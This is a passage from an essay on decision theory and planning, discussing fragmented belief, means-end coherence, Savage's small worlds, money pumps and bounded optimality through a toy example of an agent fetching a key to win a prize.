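This lets us apply expected utility to agents that can't see everything that follows from their beliefs. It also explains what happens when somebody asks the unconnected agent, "What about the key?" The agent learns nothing new about the room, but it can now use a belief it could already use for betting to get the prize as well.

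Elga and Rayo can also require some logical competence without requiring omniscience. An agent that understands "and", "or" and "not" must get the obvious connections right among the sentences it has in mind. In a second story, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but he can't see this at first. He works through it part by part, and each part gives him another piece of logic to use from then on. By the end, the sentence has probability 0 in every row and he turns down the bet. Attending to the next part is itself a choice with an expected utility, so not stopping to think can be irrational too.

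If we extend this standard from logic to plans, whether the unconnected agent meets it depends on what the agent is thinking about. If it is thinking about the key, the door and the prize together, it should have made the obvious connection between them. If it is thinking only about the coin, it meets the standard, though it may still have been irrational not to stop and think. Under the usual theory, which uses one probability function for every choice, the agent fails to maximise expected utility in both cases.

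If we could add a new row whenever two choices clash, every choice would be rational by some row, much as every policy is optimal for some utility function over histories. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that the table could become a "laundry-list". They want rows that are narrow enough to account for the agent's behaviour but broad enough to describe it systematically. Separate rows for betting and acting would be more convincing if the unconnected agent also failed to fetch ladders and look up passwords when it would bet that it needed them.

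Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, object that each part of a divided mind is still omniscient about its own contents. If one part contains the facts about all 200 doors and the general rule for combining them, it must also contain the conclusion that the first key leads to the prize. We could avoid this by dividing the facts among many more parts, but the agent might then fail to draw even the easiest conclusions. Elga and Rayo could answer that the agent doesn't have the later conclusions in mind. Bjerring and Tang doubt that this works, because if someone has two sentences and the rule for joining them in mind, it is hard to see why a slightly longer combination of them would be out of reach.

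Schwarz makes a related complaint in a 2026 blog post, *Logical omniscience*. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. A poor chess player may know every move the opponent could make and still walk into a checkmate two moves away. Schwarz knows of no model of divided belief that explains why the number of facts should matter, and suspects that people often fail because they have trouble retrieving information in the form a choice requires. The room example involves only about three facts, so divided belief is more plausible there than in chess.

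### Intending the end but not the means

Many philosophers would explain what is wrong with leaving the key behind in terms of means-end coherence rather than probabilities. Means-end coherence requires an agent that intends to get the prize, and knows it needs the key, to either intend to fetch the key or give up on the prize.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality, an agent is incoherent if it intends an end, believes it will achieve that end only if it now intends a certain means, and doesn't intend that means. An agent that could also climb through the window can coherently intend to get the prize and still leave the key behind. The belief has to be about intending the means because a dentist who intends to pull a tooth knows that it will hurt but needn't intend the pain, though she does need to intend to use her instruments. The word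 "now" is needed because a student starting a doctorate needn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork.

None of the three coin-takers is incoherent in this sense. They all want the prize, but each has settled on the coin, so none of them intends to get the prize. Even if the unconnected agent did intend to get the prize, it would be coherent as long as it never came to believe that it needed the key. The requirement applies only to an agent that already knows which means is necessary, and reasoning backwards is how an agent finds that out. So means-end coherence can't oblige an agent to reason backwards.

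It also comes apart from expected utility in both directions:

| Agent | Chance that the key works | Means-end coherent? | Maximises expected utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to get the prize and fetches the key | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Intends to get the prize and fetches the key | 0.1 | Yes | No, it gets 0 instead of 1 |
| Gives up the prize and takes the coin | 0.9 | Yes | No, it gets 1 instead of 8 |
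| Intends to get the prize but not to fetch the key, then gives up and takes the coin | 0.1 | Not until it gives up | Yes |

Expected utility ranks actions without taking intentions into account. Means-end coherence constrains intentions regardless of how worthwhile the ends are, so an agent can satisfy it by dropping an end that was well worth pursuing.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can satisfy the means-end requirement by giving up its end. On the narrow-scope version, if an agent intends to get the prize and believes that to do so it must intend to fetch the key, rationality requires it to intend to fetch the key. On the wide-scope version, rationality only rules out having that intention and belief without intending to fetch the key. The agent can comply by intending to fetch the key, giving up its intention to get the prize, or giving up the belief that it needs the key.

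The usual argument for the wide-scope version is about a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If we ought to do what rationality requires, the narrow-scope version implies that he ought to intend the murder merely because he intends to stay in power. The narrow-scope version would likewise require an agent that had decided on the prize to fetch a key that works one time in ten, although the coin is better. The wide-scope version doesn't specify which of the three ways out to take, so expected utility can help the agent choose. It should fetch the key if the key is good and give up the prize if the key is bad.

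The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes the symmetry objection to this version, which is that the three ways of complying count equally but don't seem equally rational. If an agent doesn't intend to fetch the key, and only for that reason stops believing it needs the key, that is wishful thinking. Giving up the prize may also seem more like escaping the requirement than meeting it. Defenders such as John Broome reply that separate rules govern what we may base our attitudes on, and that wishful thinking breaks one of those rules even when it restores coherence.

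Another problem arises when someone can't change their mind. If the ruler can't stop intending to stay in power or change his belief about the rival, he can be coherent only by intending the murder. Bratman answers that we have a reason to be coherent because we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that someone stuck with an end isn't governing himself in that respect. But the ruler may not realise that he is stuck. He could think the matter over carefully and decide to go ahead, which looks like self-government.

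Some philosophers doubt that we have any reason to be coherent as such. Joseph Raz thinks incoherence only shows that an agent isn't functioning well, not that it has a reason to be coherent on each occasion. Niko Kolodny argues that the demand for coherence we seem to feel comes from our own beliefs about what we have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this idea with a woman who knows she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss. Instead, she comes to intend to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for killing him. She goes against her own view of her reasons, yet she still seems to satisfy some requirement.

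Jonathan Way defends the requirement by arguing that incoherence is wasteful. Someone who keeps intending an end without intending the means goes on monitoring their progress towards something they won't achieve. An expected utility calculation could include this waste, but it might be small.

Even if the requirement is real, it can't work just as one more goal. An agent that doesn't take the means to its ends won't take the means to the new end of being coherent either. Philosophers compare this with a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts that too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. The unconnected agent could be in the same position. If we gave it the belief that a key to the prize's door is a way to get the prize, it would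 have one more belief to combine with the others. It needs a process that combines its beliefs, and trying out sequences from the start would do that just as well as working back from the prize.

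## How far ahead a utility maximiser must look

A process that turns beliefs into plans must stop looking ahead at some point. The agent in the room has only two steps to think about, but what it does with the prize will affect what it can do next week, and so on for the rest of its life. Savage (1972), in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, describes two attitudes to planning ahead with the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it".

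Looking before you leap means treating a chain of decisions as a single decision, the choice of a policy. In Savage's example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. If they add the sixth and it is rotten, they will have to decide what to do about breakfast. Savage therefore lists longer acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it is rotten. If we keep lengthening the acts, the only decision left is how to live from now on.

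That single decision is the ideal behind Savage's theory, but he calls it "utterly ridiculous" to expect anyone to make it. His objection is that nobody could carry out the task, not that the person might come to regret the policy. Suppose someone has two options each day, and one of two pieces of news arrives each night. A policy for a week must give an action for each of 127 situations, so there are 2^127 policies, or more than 10^38. Working back from the last day avoids listing every policy, but the number of situations still doubles every day, and within a year it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Savage thought that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way.

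He therefore allows people to put off most decisions until they arise, and to confine their attention to a problem small enough to think through before they act, which he calls a small world. He has no general rule for choosing a small world and thinks it takes judgement and experience, though he says people mostly agree in practice on which to choose.

### A number for holding the key

In one of Savage's small worlds, Jones has to choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The simplest analysis treats these as three definite outcomes, though each is a gamble in a larger world that includes more of what could happen to him. The convertible will be worth more if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will wish he had kept the money if somebody in his family falls ill.

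We can do the same in the room by treating "holding the key" as an outcome worth 9. Fetching the key is then worth 9 − 1 = 8, and the agent can compare this with the coin by looking just one step ahead. The short-sighted agent also looks one step ahead, but it goes wrong because it gives no value to holding the key.

The shortcut works only if 9 is the best the agent can expect once it has the key. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that assigning such a value assumes the agent will go on maximising. Savage similarly treats a lottery prize as an opportunity to choose among several acts, and lets the best of those acts stand for all of them.

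Savage also identifies a condition that is easier to overlook: the difference in value between two small-world outcomes must not depend on which small-world event occurs. Suppose the key is on its hook only one day in four, and an agent that finds the hook empty goes home with nothing. On the days when the key is there, the lock is often jammed, so the key works only six times in ten. On the other days it would always work, but the caretaker is carrying it. Over all days, the key works nine times in ten (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9), so holding it seems to be worth 9. Going to the hook then seems to be worth 0.25 × 9 − 1 = 1.25, slightly more than the coin. But the agent can get the key only on days when it is worth 6, so going to the hook is really worth 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 0.5, and the agent should take the coin.

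An observer who kept using the value 9 would infer the wrong probability from an agent that valued the trip correctly. The trip is worth 0.5, and 9 × 1/6 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent would seem to think the key is on the hook one day in six. Savage shows that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give wrong probabilities in this way. He thought the danger was remote but admitted he had no practical test for it. He was more confident about lotteries with numbered tickets, because the winning number usually has no other bearing on a person's life.

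The 9 still has to be found, either through backward induction by the agent or a designer, or through many rounds of trial and error. An agent in a small world can therefore act by looking only a little way ahead, provided that the value it uses already reflects what comes later.

How far we should trust such a value depends on the case. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that we construct small worlds, and that an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which may or may not be convincing. It compares a person's decision with that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. The comparison is good for a lock with a long record of opening nine times in ten. It is weaker for Jones, who has no such record to show how the next ten years will affect his enjoyment of a convertible.

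### Plans that the agent will abandon

The value of 9 also depends on the agent still wanting to try the door once it has the key. An agent whose preferences change can't count on that.

In another version of the example, the prize is certain but delayed. Fetching the key is worth −6 and happens tomorrow, and the prize is worth 10 and comes the day after. There is no coin, so doing nothing is worth 0. On any given day, the agent counts that day's outcomes in full and all later ones at half. Today, the plan is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, so the agent favours it. Tomorrow, fetching the key will count in full and the prize still at half, so the plan will be worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 and the agent will prefer to do nothing.

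Caring less about the future isn't enough to cause this reversal. An agent that halved the value of everything for each day of delay would value the plan at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.25 × 10 = −0.5 today and at −1 tomorrow, so it would turn the plan down both times. The value of everything in the plan doubles from today to tomorrow, which can't change whether the plan is better than nothing.

Decision theorists distinguish several ways an agent can make a series of choices. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls an agent myopic if it treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. A naive agent considers whole plans and starts on the one that looks best now, without considering whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and takes those predictions as given when it chooses now. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of a resolute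 agent, which adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer something else.

Suppose the caretaker offers, for a payment of 1 today, to make sure that the agent fetches the key tomorrow.

| Way of choosing | Today | Tomorrow | Value by today's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to fetch the key and sees no reason to pay | Gives up | 0 |
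| Sophisticated | Pays 1 to bind itself | Fetches the key because it has to | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Resolute | Plans to fetch the key and doesn't pay | Fetches the key although it would rather not | 2 |

The naive agent can end up worse off than if it had done nothing. Suppose the caretaker isn't there, but the plan requires a map that costs 0.5 today. The naive agent values the plan at 1.5, buys the map, abandons the plan tomorrow and ends at −0.5. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would abandon the plan, so it keeps its 0.5.

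In this example, reasoning back from the last decision changes what the agent does. If the agent compares whole plans, fetching the key without the caretaker's help scores 2 and paying him first scores 1, so it doesn't pay. An agent using backward induction starts with tomorrow's choice, foresees that it will give up unless something stops it, and therefore pays. The earlier proof that the two methods agree doesn't apply here because it assumed that preferences stay the same.

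The sophisticated agent has to predict its own choice, but it doesn't have to derive subgoals from the prize. It could learn to predict its choice from the experience of giving up on a few plans. A habit agent could learn to pay the caretaker without predicting anything.

Sophisticated choice can also lead to results that look self-defeating. Someone may want to watch one episode of a series and prefer none to two, but know that after one they will want a second. A sophisticated chooser leaves the television off, even though they prefer one episode to none both now and later.

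### When the preferences stay the same

Preferences that never change can cause the same trouble if they violate the independence axiom. For example, the earlier agent gave extra weight to a gamble's worst result. At the start, when a fire alarm might still sound, it scored planning to try the door at 1.25 and planning to sell the key at 0.25. But once it had the key and no alarm had sounded, it preferred to sell.

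This also affects the first choice, because the agent could take the coin, which scores 1, instead of going for the key. A naive agent values the trip for the key at 1.25, so it goes for the key and then sells it. A sophisticated agent knows that it would sell the key, so it values the trip at 0.25 and takes the coin. If it could commit itself to trying the door for a fee of 0.1, it would pay, because the trip would then score 1.15. But in every outcome it would end up 0.1 worse off than if it had carried out the same plan without paying.

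Many people's preferences violate independence. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a choice between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires people to choose the cautious option in both cases or the risky one in both.

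These preferences become inconsistent over time in the same way. Suppose the second choice uses a hundred tickets, 89 of which win nothing, and people learn whether they have one of the 89 before they choose. Before they find out, they prefer the chance of five million. Those who are still in the draw then choose between a certain million and a 10 in 11 chance of five million, and many will now want the certain million. When somebody pointed out to Savage that his own answers to Allais's questions were inconsistent, he revised them.

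An expected utility maximiser with stable preferences doesn't have this problem. As Tarsney explains, it ranks the parts of the tree that lie ahead by their expected utility, regardless of its past choices. The plan that looks best at the start is therefore still best later, and naive, sophisticated and resolute choice lead to the same result. For such an agent, reasoning backwards is only one way to do the calculation.

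### Reasoning backwards into a loss

An agent can do backward induction perfectly and still not maximise expected utility. Suppose it judges every plan by its worst possible result. Working back from the end, it finds that fetching the key could leave it with a utility of −1, so it takes the coin instead. It would do the same even if the key worked 999 times in 1,000. An expected utility maximiser that values the prize at 10 would fetch the key at those odds.

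An agent with circular preferences has a more serious problem. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But they can taste the difference between one and three, and prefer three because they have a sweet tooth. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. No utility function fits these preferences, because each cup in the circle would need a higher number than the next.

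A money pump is a series of offers that exploits such preferences. Suppose the drinker has the cup with one lump. A seller offers to swap it for a cup with three lumps, then to swap that for a cup with two, and then to give back the original cup if the drinker returns the cup with two lumps and pays a penny. A drinker who considers each offer in isolation accepts all three and ends up with the original cup and a penny less.

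Foresight stops this pump. The drinker knows that they would accept the last offer, so accepting the second means ending with one lump and a penny less. They prefer three lumps to that, so they will refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending with three lumps, which they prefer to one, so they accept it and lose nothing.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found that a persistent seller can exploit even a customer who plans ahead. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, explains how, using an ice-cream seller who repeats an offer if the customer refuses it. Refusing once therefore doesn't guarantee that the customer keeps what she has. If she works back from her final decision, she accepts all three trades and ends up paying for the ice cream she started with.

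One objection to this pump is that the customer has to predict what she would do after making a choice that backward induction rules out. If she had just chosen irrationally, it isn't clear why she should trust herself to choose rationally afterwards. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this objection with decision problems in which the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series of choices.

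Gustafsson's book has a pump of this kind that asks for the money first. The drinker again starts with one lump, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. Pay a penny and keep the cup with one lump.
2. Swap it for two lumps.
3. Swap it for three lumps.

The drinker would accept the third offer, because they prefer three lumps to one. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to three lumps, and they prefer two lumps to three, so they would accept the second. Refusing the first would then lead to two lumps. They would rather have one lump and a penny less, so they accept the first offer and pay a penny to keep the cup they already have.

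| Drinker | Ordinary pump | Pump that asks for money first |
|---|---|---|
| Considers each offer in isolation | One lump, a penny poorer | Three lumps, nothing paid |
| Works back from the last offer | Three lumps, nothing paid | One lump, a penny poorer |

Whether foresight helps or hurts depends on the order of the offers. Gustafsson shows that if a penny is never enough to reverse the drinker's preferences, a longer series of offers can make them pay over a million dollars at the first one. Better reasoning about later choices can't fix this, because the preferences themselves are flawed.

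### Avoiding the pump without a utility function

The drinker could escape both pumps by following a policy such as never paying for a cup they could have kept for free. Rabinowicz points out that a resolute chooser can't be exploited, and he questions whether being exploitable must be a sign of irrationality. But a drinker with circular preferences would sometimes have to refuse a cup they preferred to anything else still available.

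A similar policy requires less of an agent whose preferences have gaps. Suppose the agent has won the prize, and the caretaker also has a letter for it from an old friend. The agent can't say which it would rather have. It isn't indifferent between them, because it still can't say which it would rather have when we take 1 unit off the prize. The agent can keep the prize or hand it back. If it hands the prize back, it must choose between the letter and the prize less 1. Handing the prize back doesn't seem irrational, because the letter is no worse than the prize. Nor does then choosing the prize less 1, because it is no worse than the letter. But an agent that does both loses 1 unit it could have kept.

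In his post on coherence theorems, Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has handed back the prize must take the letter.

This agent avoids the loss without being an expected utility maximiser. Suppose it makes three separate choices, and nothing it turned down in one affects the next. It might take the letter over the prize, and the prize less 1 over the letter, but it would always take the prize over the prize less 1. For a utility function u to fit those choices, we would need

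u(prize less 1) ≥ u(letter) ≥ u(prize) > u(prize less 1),

which is impossible.

Gustafsson objects in a forum reply that an agent with a policy of this kind has no reason to follow it when the time comes. Once the prize is gone, the only options are the letter and the prize less 1, and neither is worse than the other. It shouldn't matter to the agent that it could have kept the prize earlier. This objection relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability in his book, the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

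He also argues that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices must be irrational, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are already at fault. In his view, handing back the prize and then taking the prize minus 1 is an irrational series, but neither step is irrational by itself. He therefore blames the gap in the agent's preferences. He concedes that the example is a poor way to make money, since the agent might choose the letter.

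The dispute is mainly about whether the past should affect what the agent chooses now. The case for ignoring the past is strong when remembering it would require the agent to act against its current preferences. In the slow prize example, the resolute agent pays 6 tomorrow for something it then values at 5. Thornley's policy never requires the agent with the letter to do anything like that, because the agent doesn't prefer the prize less 1 to the letter. It has to choose between them somehow, and what it turned down earlier seems a reasonable guide. Separability would have to forbid this use of the past too, which is harder to justify.

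Another response is that having the prize less 1 after giving up the whole prize is a different outcome from having it otherwise, so the agent could dislike the first without disliking the second. Gustafsson makes the familiar reply that if we could divide outcomes freely, we could excuse any series of choices. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it isn't rational to care about this one.

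Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, gives this worry more weight. A money pump requires the same outcome to appear at several points in the tree, which may be impossible if the agent cares about which choices it has made. Schwarz suggests testing rules of choice on an agent that cares only about money, since a rule that is right for every agent must also be right for that one. He expects this to rule out many rivals to expected utility, but not to prove that expected utility is correct.

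Even Gustafsson, who argues that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, finds only something close to one for continuity. Tarsney assumes expected utility in his work on artificial agents, but he doubts the common justification that any process of optimisation will eliminate agents vulnerable to sure losses.

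## The case for making planning part of rationality

Nothing in expected utility theory has yet required an agent to plan. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the theory therefore leaves out part of what makes an agent rational. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, calls the ability to make and execute plans the essence of a rational agent. His argument is short:

1. An agent acts on the world, and a rational agent does so intelligently.
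2. A rational agent must therefore be able to select actions and perform them.
3. Agents select actions by planning, and they perform them by carrying out plans.
4. So a rational agent must be able to make plans and carry them out.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, and the habit agent looks like a counterexample to it, because it selects the key without planning. Pollock recognises that agents have faster methods than planning, and describes "quick and inflexible" modules that do a particular job fast as long as the environment meets certain conditions. The habit agent's stored values are like this, since they give the right action immediately as long as the lock keeps its old odds. Defending the premise therefore requires some further reason to think that planning is the proper way to select actions and that all other methods are substitutes for it.

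### Choosing whole plans

Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that classical decision theory is wrong to evaluate actions one at a time, because the value of an action can depend on what else the agent does.

In one of his examples, an agent has a ton of gold and a ton of silver to move, and a one-ton truck. The agent could carry both loads in one trip, at the risk of damaging the springs. Suppose each load is worth 10 once delivered, a trip costs 1, and the expected damage from overloading is 6. Taking both loads at once is worth 20 − 1 − 6 = 13, while taking only one is worth 9, so overloading the truck is the best single action. But making two trips is worth 18, and taking the gold alone is a good action only because it is part of that plan.

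Actions can also interfere with each other, so two choices that each look best alone may work badly together. A delivery robot with a low battery may do best to recharge before dropping off a package. But if it chooses a cheap charging station on the far side of town and has an afternoon of errands there, it may do better to deliver the package first. Pollock concludes that rational agents choose between plans, and that a single action is rational only because it is part of a rationally chosen plan.

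Decision theorists can accept most of this. Fetching the key is worth −1 if nothing follows it, but we have been evaluating it as part of a policy from the start. Savage also let people extend their acts as far as they liked. An agent can still choose one action at a time if the value of each action includes what comes afterwards. Taking the gold alone is then worth 9 for this trip plus 9 for the next, and the total of 18 is more than 13. A habit agent that had stored those values would load the gold alone and come back for the silver.

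So Pollock's examples show that we have to judge an agent by whole courses of action, but not that the agent has to put them together itself.

### Whether there is a best plan

Pollock also thinks it would be a mistake to replace actions with plans and leave the rest of the theory unchanged, because outside toy problems there is usually no best plan to choose.

Suppose the agent could charge its battery after finishing in the room, and that this is worth 8. The plan to fetch the key is worth 8, but "take the coin, then charge the battery" is worth 9, so the key plan isn't the best. The coin-and-battery plan isn't the best either, because "fetch the key, try the door, then charge the battery" is worth 16, and adding another worthwhile task would no doubt beat that too. Pollock argues that we can almost always beat a plan by adding something unrelated and worthwhile to one of its competitors.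 If rational agents adopted only plans with no better competitor, they would never adopt any.

The exception is a plan that covers everything the agent will ever do, because nothing can be added to it. Such a plan is Savage's single choice of how to live, which Pollock rejects for the same reason Savage did.

His alternative is to judge changes instead of plans. An agent's master plan consists of all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out. The value of a change is

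expected value of the master plan after the change − expected value before it,

and it is rational to make the change if the result is positive. Suppose the agent has already decided to climb through the window, which gets the prize for certain and is worth 5. If it adds the key trip without dropping the window, it pays for the key and gains nothing, so the change is worth −1. If it swaps the window for the key, the change is worth 8 − 5 = 3.

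Pollock's agent acts on the best master plan it has found by the time it has to act, but it never stops looking for improvements. He distinguishes this from Herbert Simon's satisficing, where an agent accepts any plan that reaches a set threshold. A satisficer with a threshold of 4 would be content with the window even after it noticed the key.

The puzzle about adding errands depends on comparing plans of different lengths. If we add the battery to both plans, the key leads by 16 to 9, just as it led by 8 to 1 without the battery. The key also wins under Pollock's change rule. Pollock accepts that master plans can be compared by expected value, so he keeps expected utility as a measure and gives up only the idea that a planner should search for a maximum. That is a serious point about real agents, but it makes it harder to answer yes to the original question, because if no agent can find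 the best plan outside a toy problem, planning well doesn't make an agent a maximiser.

Pollock favours working back from goals as a way to find improvements, though he says it is "not the only game in town". He worries that the faster alternatives need a complete list of the relevant objects. To plan how to adopt a kitten, such a program would need to know about every kitten in the world. An agent that reasons back from its goal can conclude that it needs a key without knowing of any, and then look for one. This seems to me the best practical argument for backward reasoning, although a forward searcher could also include "look around" among the actions it tries.

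### Plans that save thinking

Another argument starts from the fact that thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, set it out in 1988 as part of a design for artificial agents. (Martha Pollack, a computer scientist, is a different person from John Pollock.) In outline:

1. Real agents can't do unlimited computation in an instant, and the world may change while they think.
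2. Decision theory compares options, but it takes the list of options as given, so somebody must already have worked out which actions serve which ends.
3. An agent therefore needs means-end reasoning to produce options, and some way to keep their number down.
4. Settled plans meet both needs.

A plan gives the agent a definite problem to work on. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today has to work out how to get it, perhaps from the library or a bookshop, and can ignore everything else they might do with the day. They can leave the details for later, as long as they settle them in time to act. A plan also rules out options that conflict with it, so someone who has decided to attend a meeting needn't consider anything that would make them miss it.

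The filter mustn't block everything, so Bratman and colleagues add an override, which lets through a few kinds of option that are worth considering further. They use the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, to show how hard the override is to set. Rosie goes to mend a faulty display and brings a replacement tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
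| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because it saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because deciding takes longer than it is worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No |
| There is a spare tube of a worse kind | Carries on | Yes |
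| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | Carries on | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes |

No setting of the override gets every case right, because reconsidering more readily makes Rosie miss fewer chances but waste more time.

Suppose the agent in the room passes some closed boxes on its way to the key, and deciding whether to switch to a box lowers its utility by 0.1. If one box in 50 is better than the key trip, by 2 units, considering a box gains 0.04 on average. This is less than 0.1, so the agent should walk past. If a box has a picture of the prize on it, and such boxes are better than the key trip half the time, again by 2 units, considering it gains 1 on average, so the agent should stop to consider it.

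These sums are themselves expected utility calculations, so the case for settled plans relies on expected utility and applies it to thinking as well as acting. Bratman and colleagues also allow that an agent with unlimited resources might compute the best course of action at every instant. Their argument therefore applies to agents with limited resources, which means all real agents but not every possible maximiser.

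The second premise is their strongest. The table of plans for the room already included "fetch the key, then try the door", which somebody had to think of. But the habit agent didn't need that entry, because it chose between single actions whose values it had learned by trial and error. Experience took the place of means-end reasoning. The premise therefore establishes only that an agent with neither suitable experience nor a helpful designer has to find its options some other way.

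### Starting from ends

In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues that a theory of instrumental rationality should start from the ends an agent is pursuing rather than from its preferences between outcomes.

On this view, we ask whether the agent in the room is pursuing the prize and, if so, whether it is doing what would get it, rather than comparing 8 with 1. Anyone who hopes to make planning part of rationality can build on this, because pursuing an end takes time and involves doing some things for the sake of others. An agent that never did one thing for the sake of another would therefore have no instrumental rationality to assess.

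But the step from there to planning is doubtful. An agent can do one thing for the sake of another without having derived the first from the second, as people do when they reach for the light switch in a dark room. A theory of ends must also cover when an agent should drop an end. If the key works one time in ten, the agent should take the coin, and it is hard to explain why without comparing how much the agent wants each. Preferences may not be the right place to start, but the theory seems to need something like them to deal with risk.

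### Judging only what the agent does

All these arguments are about what goes on inside an agent, which the definition of a rational agent in *Intelligent Agents* leaves out. For every possible sequence of perceptions, a rational agent selects the action it can expect to score highest on some measure of success, given its evidence and built-in knowledge.

By this standard, rationality depends on how well the behaviour suits the task. The three-line vacuum cleaner stops being rational if it loses a point for each move, even though nothing inside it has changed, because it keeps shuttling between two clean squares. The habit agent is rational while the key is good, but stops being rational if it keeps fetching the key after seeing enough failures.

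The definition covers every sequence of perceptions the agent might have, so an agent can't meet it by luck. One that always turned left would fetch the key if the key happened to be on the left, but it would fail when the key was on the right. An agent that crosses a road without looking also fails to meet the definition, even if it saw no traffic, because looking first would have improved its prospects.

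A philosopher who wants to know whether an agent deserves credit for its choice will still find this unsatisfying. If a designer worked out that the key was worth fetching and wrote "fetch the key" into the program, the designer seems to deserve the credit. An engineer who wants a machine that does the right thing has no reason to object to that. To that extent, the two sides want to use the word "rational" for different purposes.

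But the definition also poses a problem for engineers, because it requires the best action at every moment, and on a hard task no machine can compute that action in time.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, respond by changing what we optimise. A chess program could search to the end of the game and choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose every game on time. They call such a program calculatively rational, because it eventually gives the answer that was right when it started.

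They consider asking for the best combination of thinking and acting in each decision, but working out how much to think takes time as well. So they propose bounded optimality, which applies to the program as a whole:

best program = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, for which V(l, M, E) is highest.

V is the expected utility of running the program on the machine in the environments E, including the effects of every delay. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules, though nobody knows which. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always one the machine can meet.

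Russell and Subramanian don't require a rational agent to plan. They judge it in the first instance by what it does, not by "whether it thinks at all". If the best program includes planning, that is because planning helps.

The room gives a case where it doesn't. Suppose a notice on the wall gives the day's odds. On good days, which are nine in ten, the key works nine times in ten, and on bad days it works one time in ten. The machine can run either of two programs. The first uses a stored value, always fetches the key and takes one second. It gets 8 on good days and 0 on bad ones, an average of 7.2. The second reads the notice, tries out the possible sequences and picks the best, which takes five seconds. It gets 8 on good days and 1 on bad ones, an average of 7.3.

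| Program | Average before time costs | Time taken | If a second costs 0.05 | If a second costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 7.2 | 1 second | 7.15 | 7.19 |
| Search | 7.3 | 5 seconds | 7.05 | 7.25 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that when each second of delay lowers utility by a fixed amount, and a program is a series of ready-made procedures, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from delay. Here that is the stored value whenever a second of delay lowers utility by more than 0.025. They also prove that when the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If a guard locks the room after three seconds, the search never produces an action.

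Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, that the agent gets a signal when it arrives, and that an agent with no answer ready gets 0. On average, the stored value alone is worth 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, and the search alone 0.5 × 7.3 = 3.65. Running the stored value first and then searching gives an answer worth 7.2 if the deadline falls between one and six seconds, and 7.3 if it falls later. The average is then 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.4 × 7.3 = 6.52, so the best program uses both.

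Habit does better in this example because the notice rarely matters. If half the days were bad, the stored value would average 4 and the search 4.5, and the search would do better even with a deduction of 0.05 a second. Under bounded optimality, whether a rational agent should plan depends on its machine, its task and how much delay lowers its score. Bounded optimality also doesn't explain how to find the best program, which may require a lot of planning by someone other than the agent.

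### Plans nobody thinks through

An agent that plans needn't think its plans through. In *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning*, Andreou (2004) defends forming an intention without considering whether one will carry it out, which she calls myopic planning. A myopic planner may care about distant results as much as anyone, so myopic planning is different from the short-sighted agent's failing.

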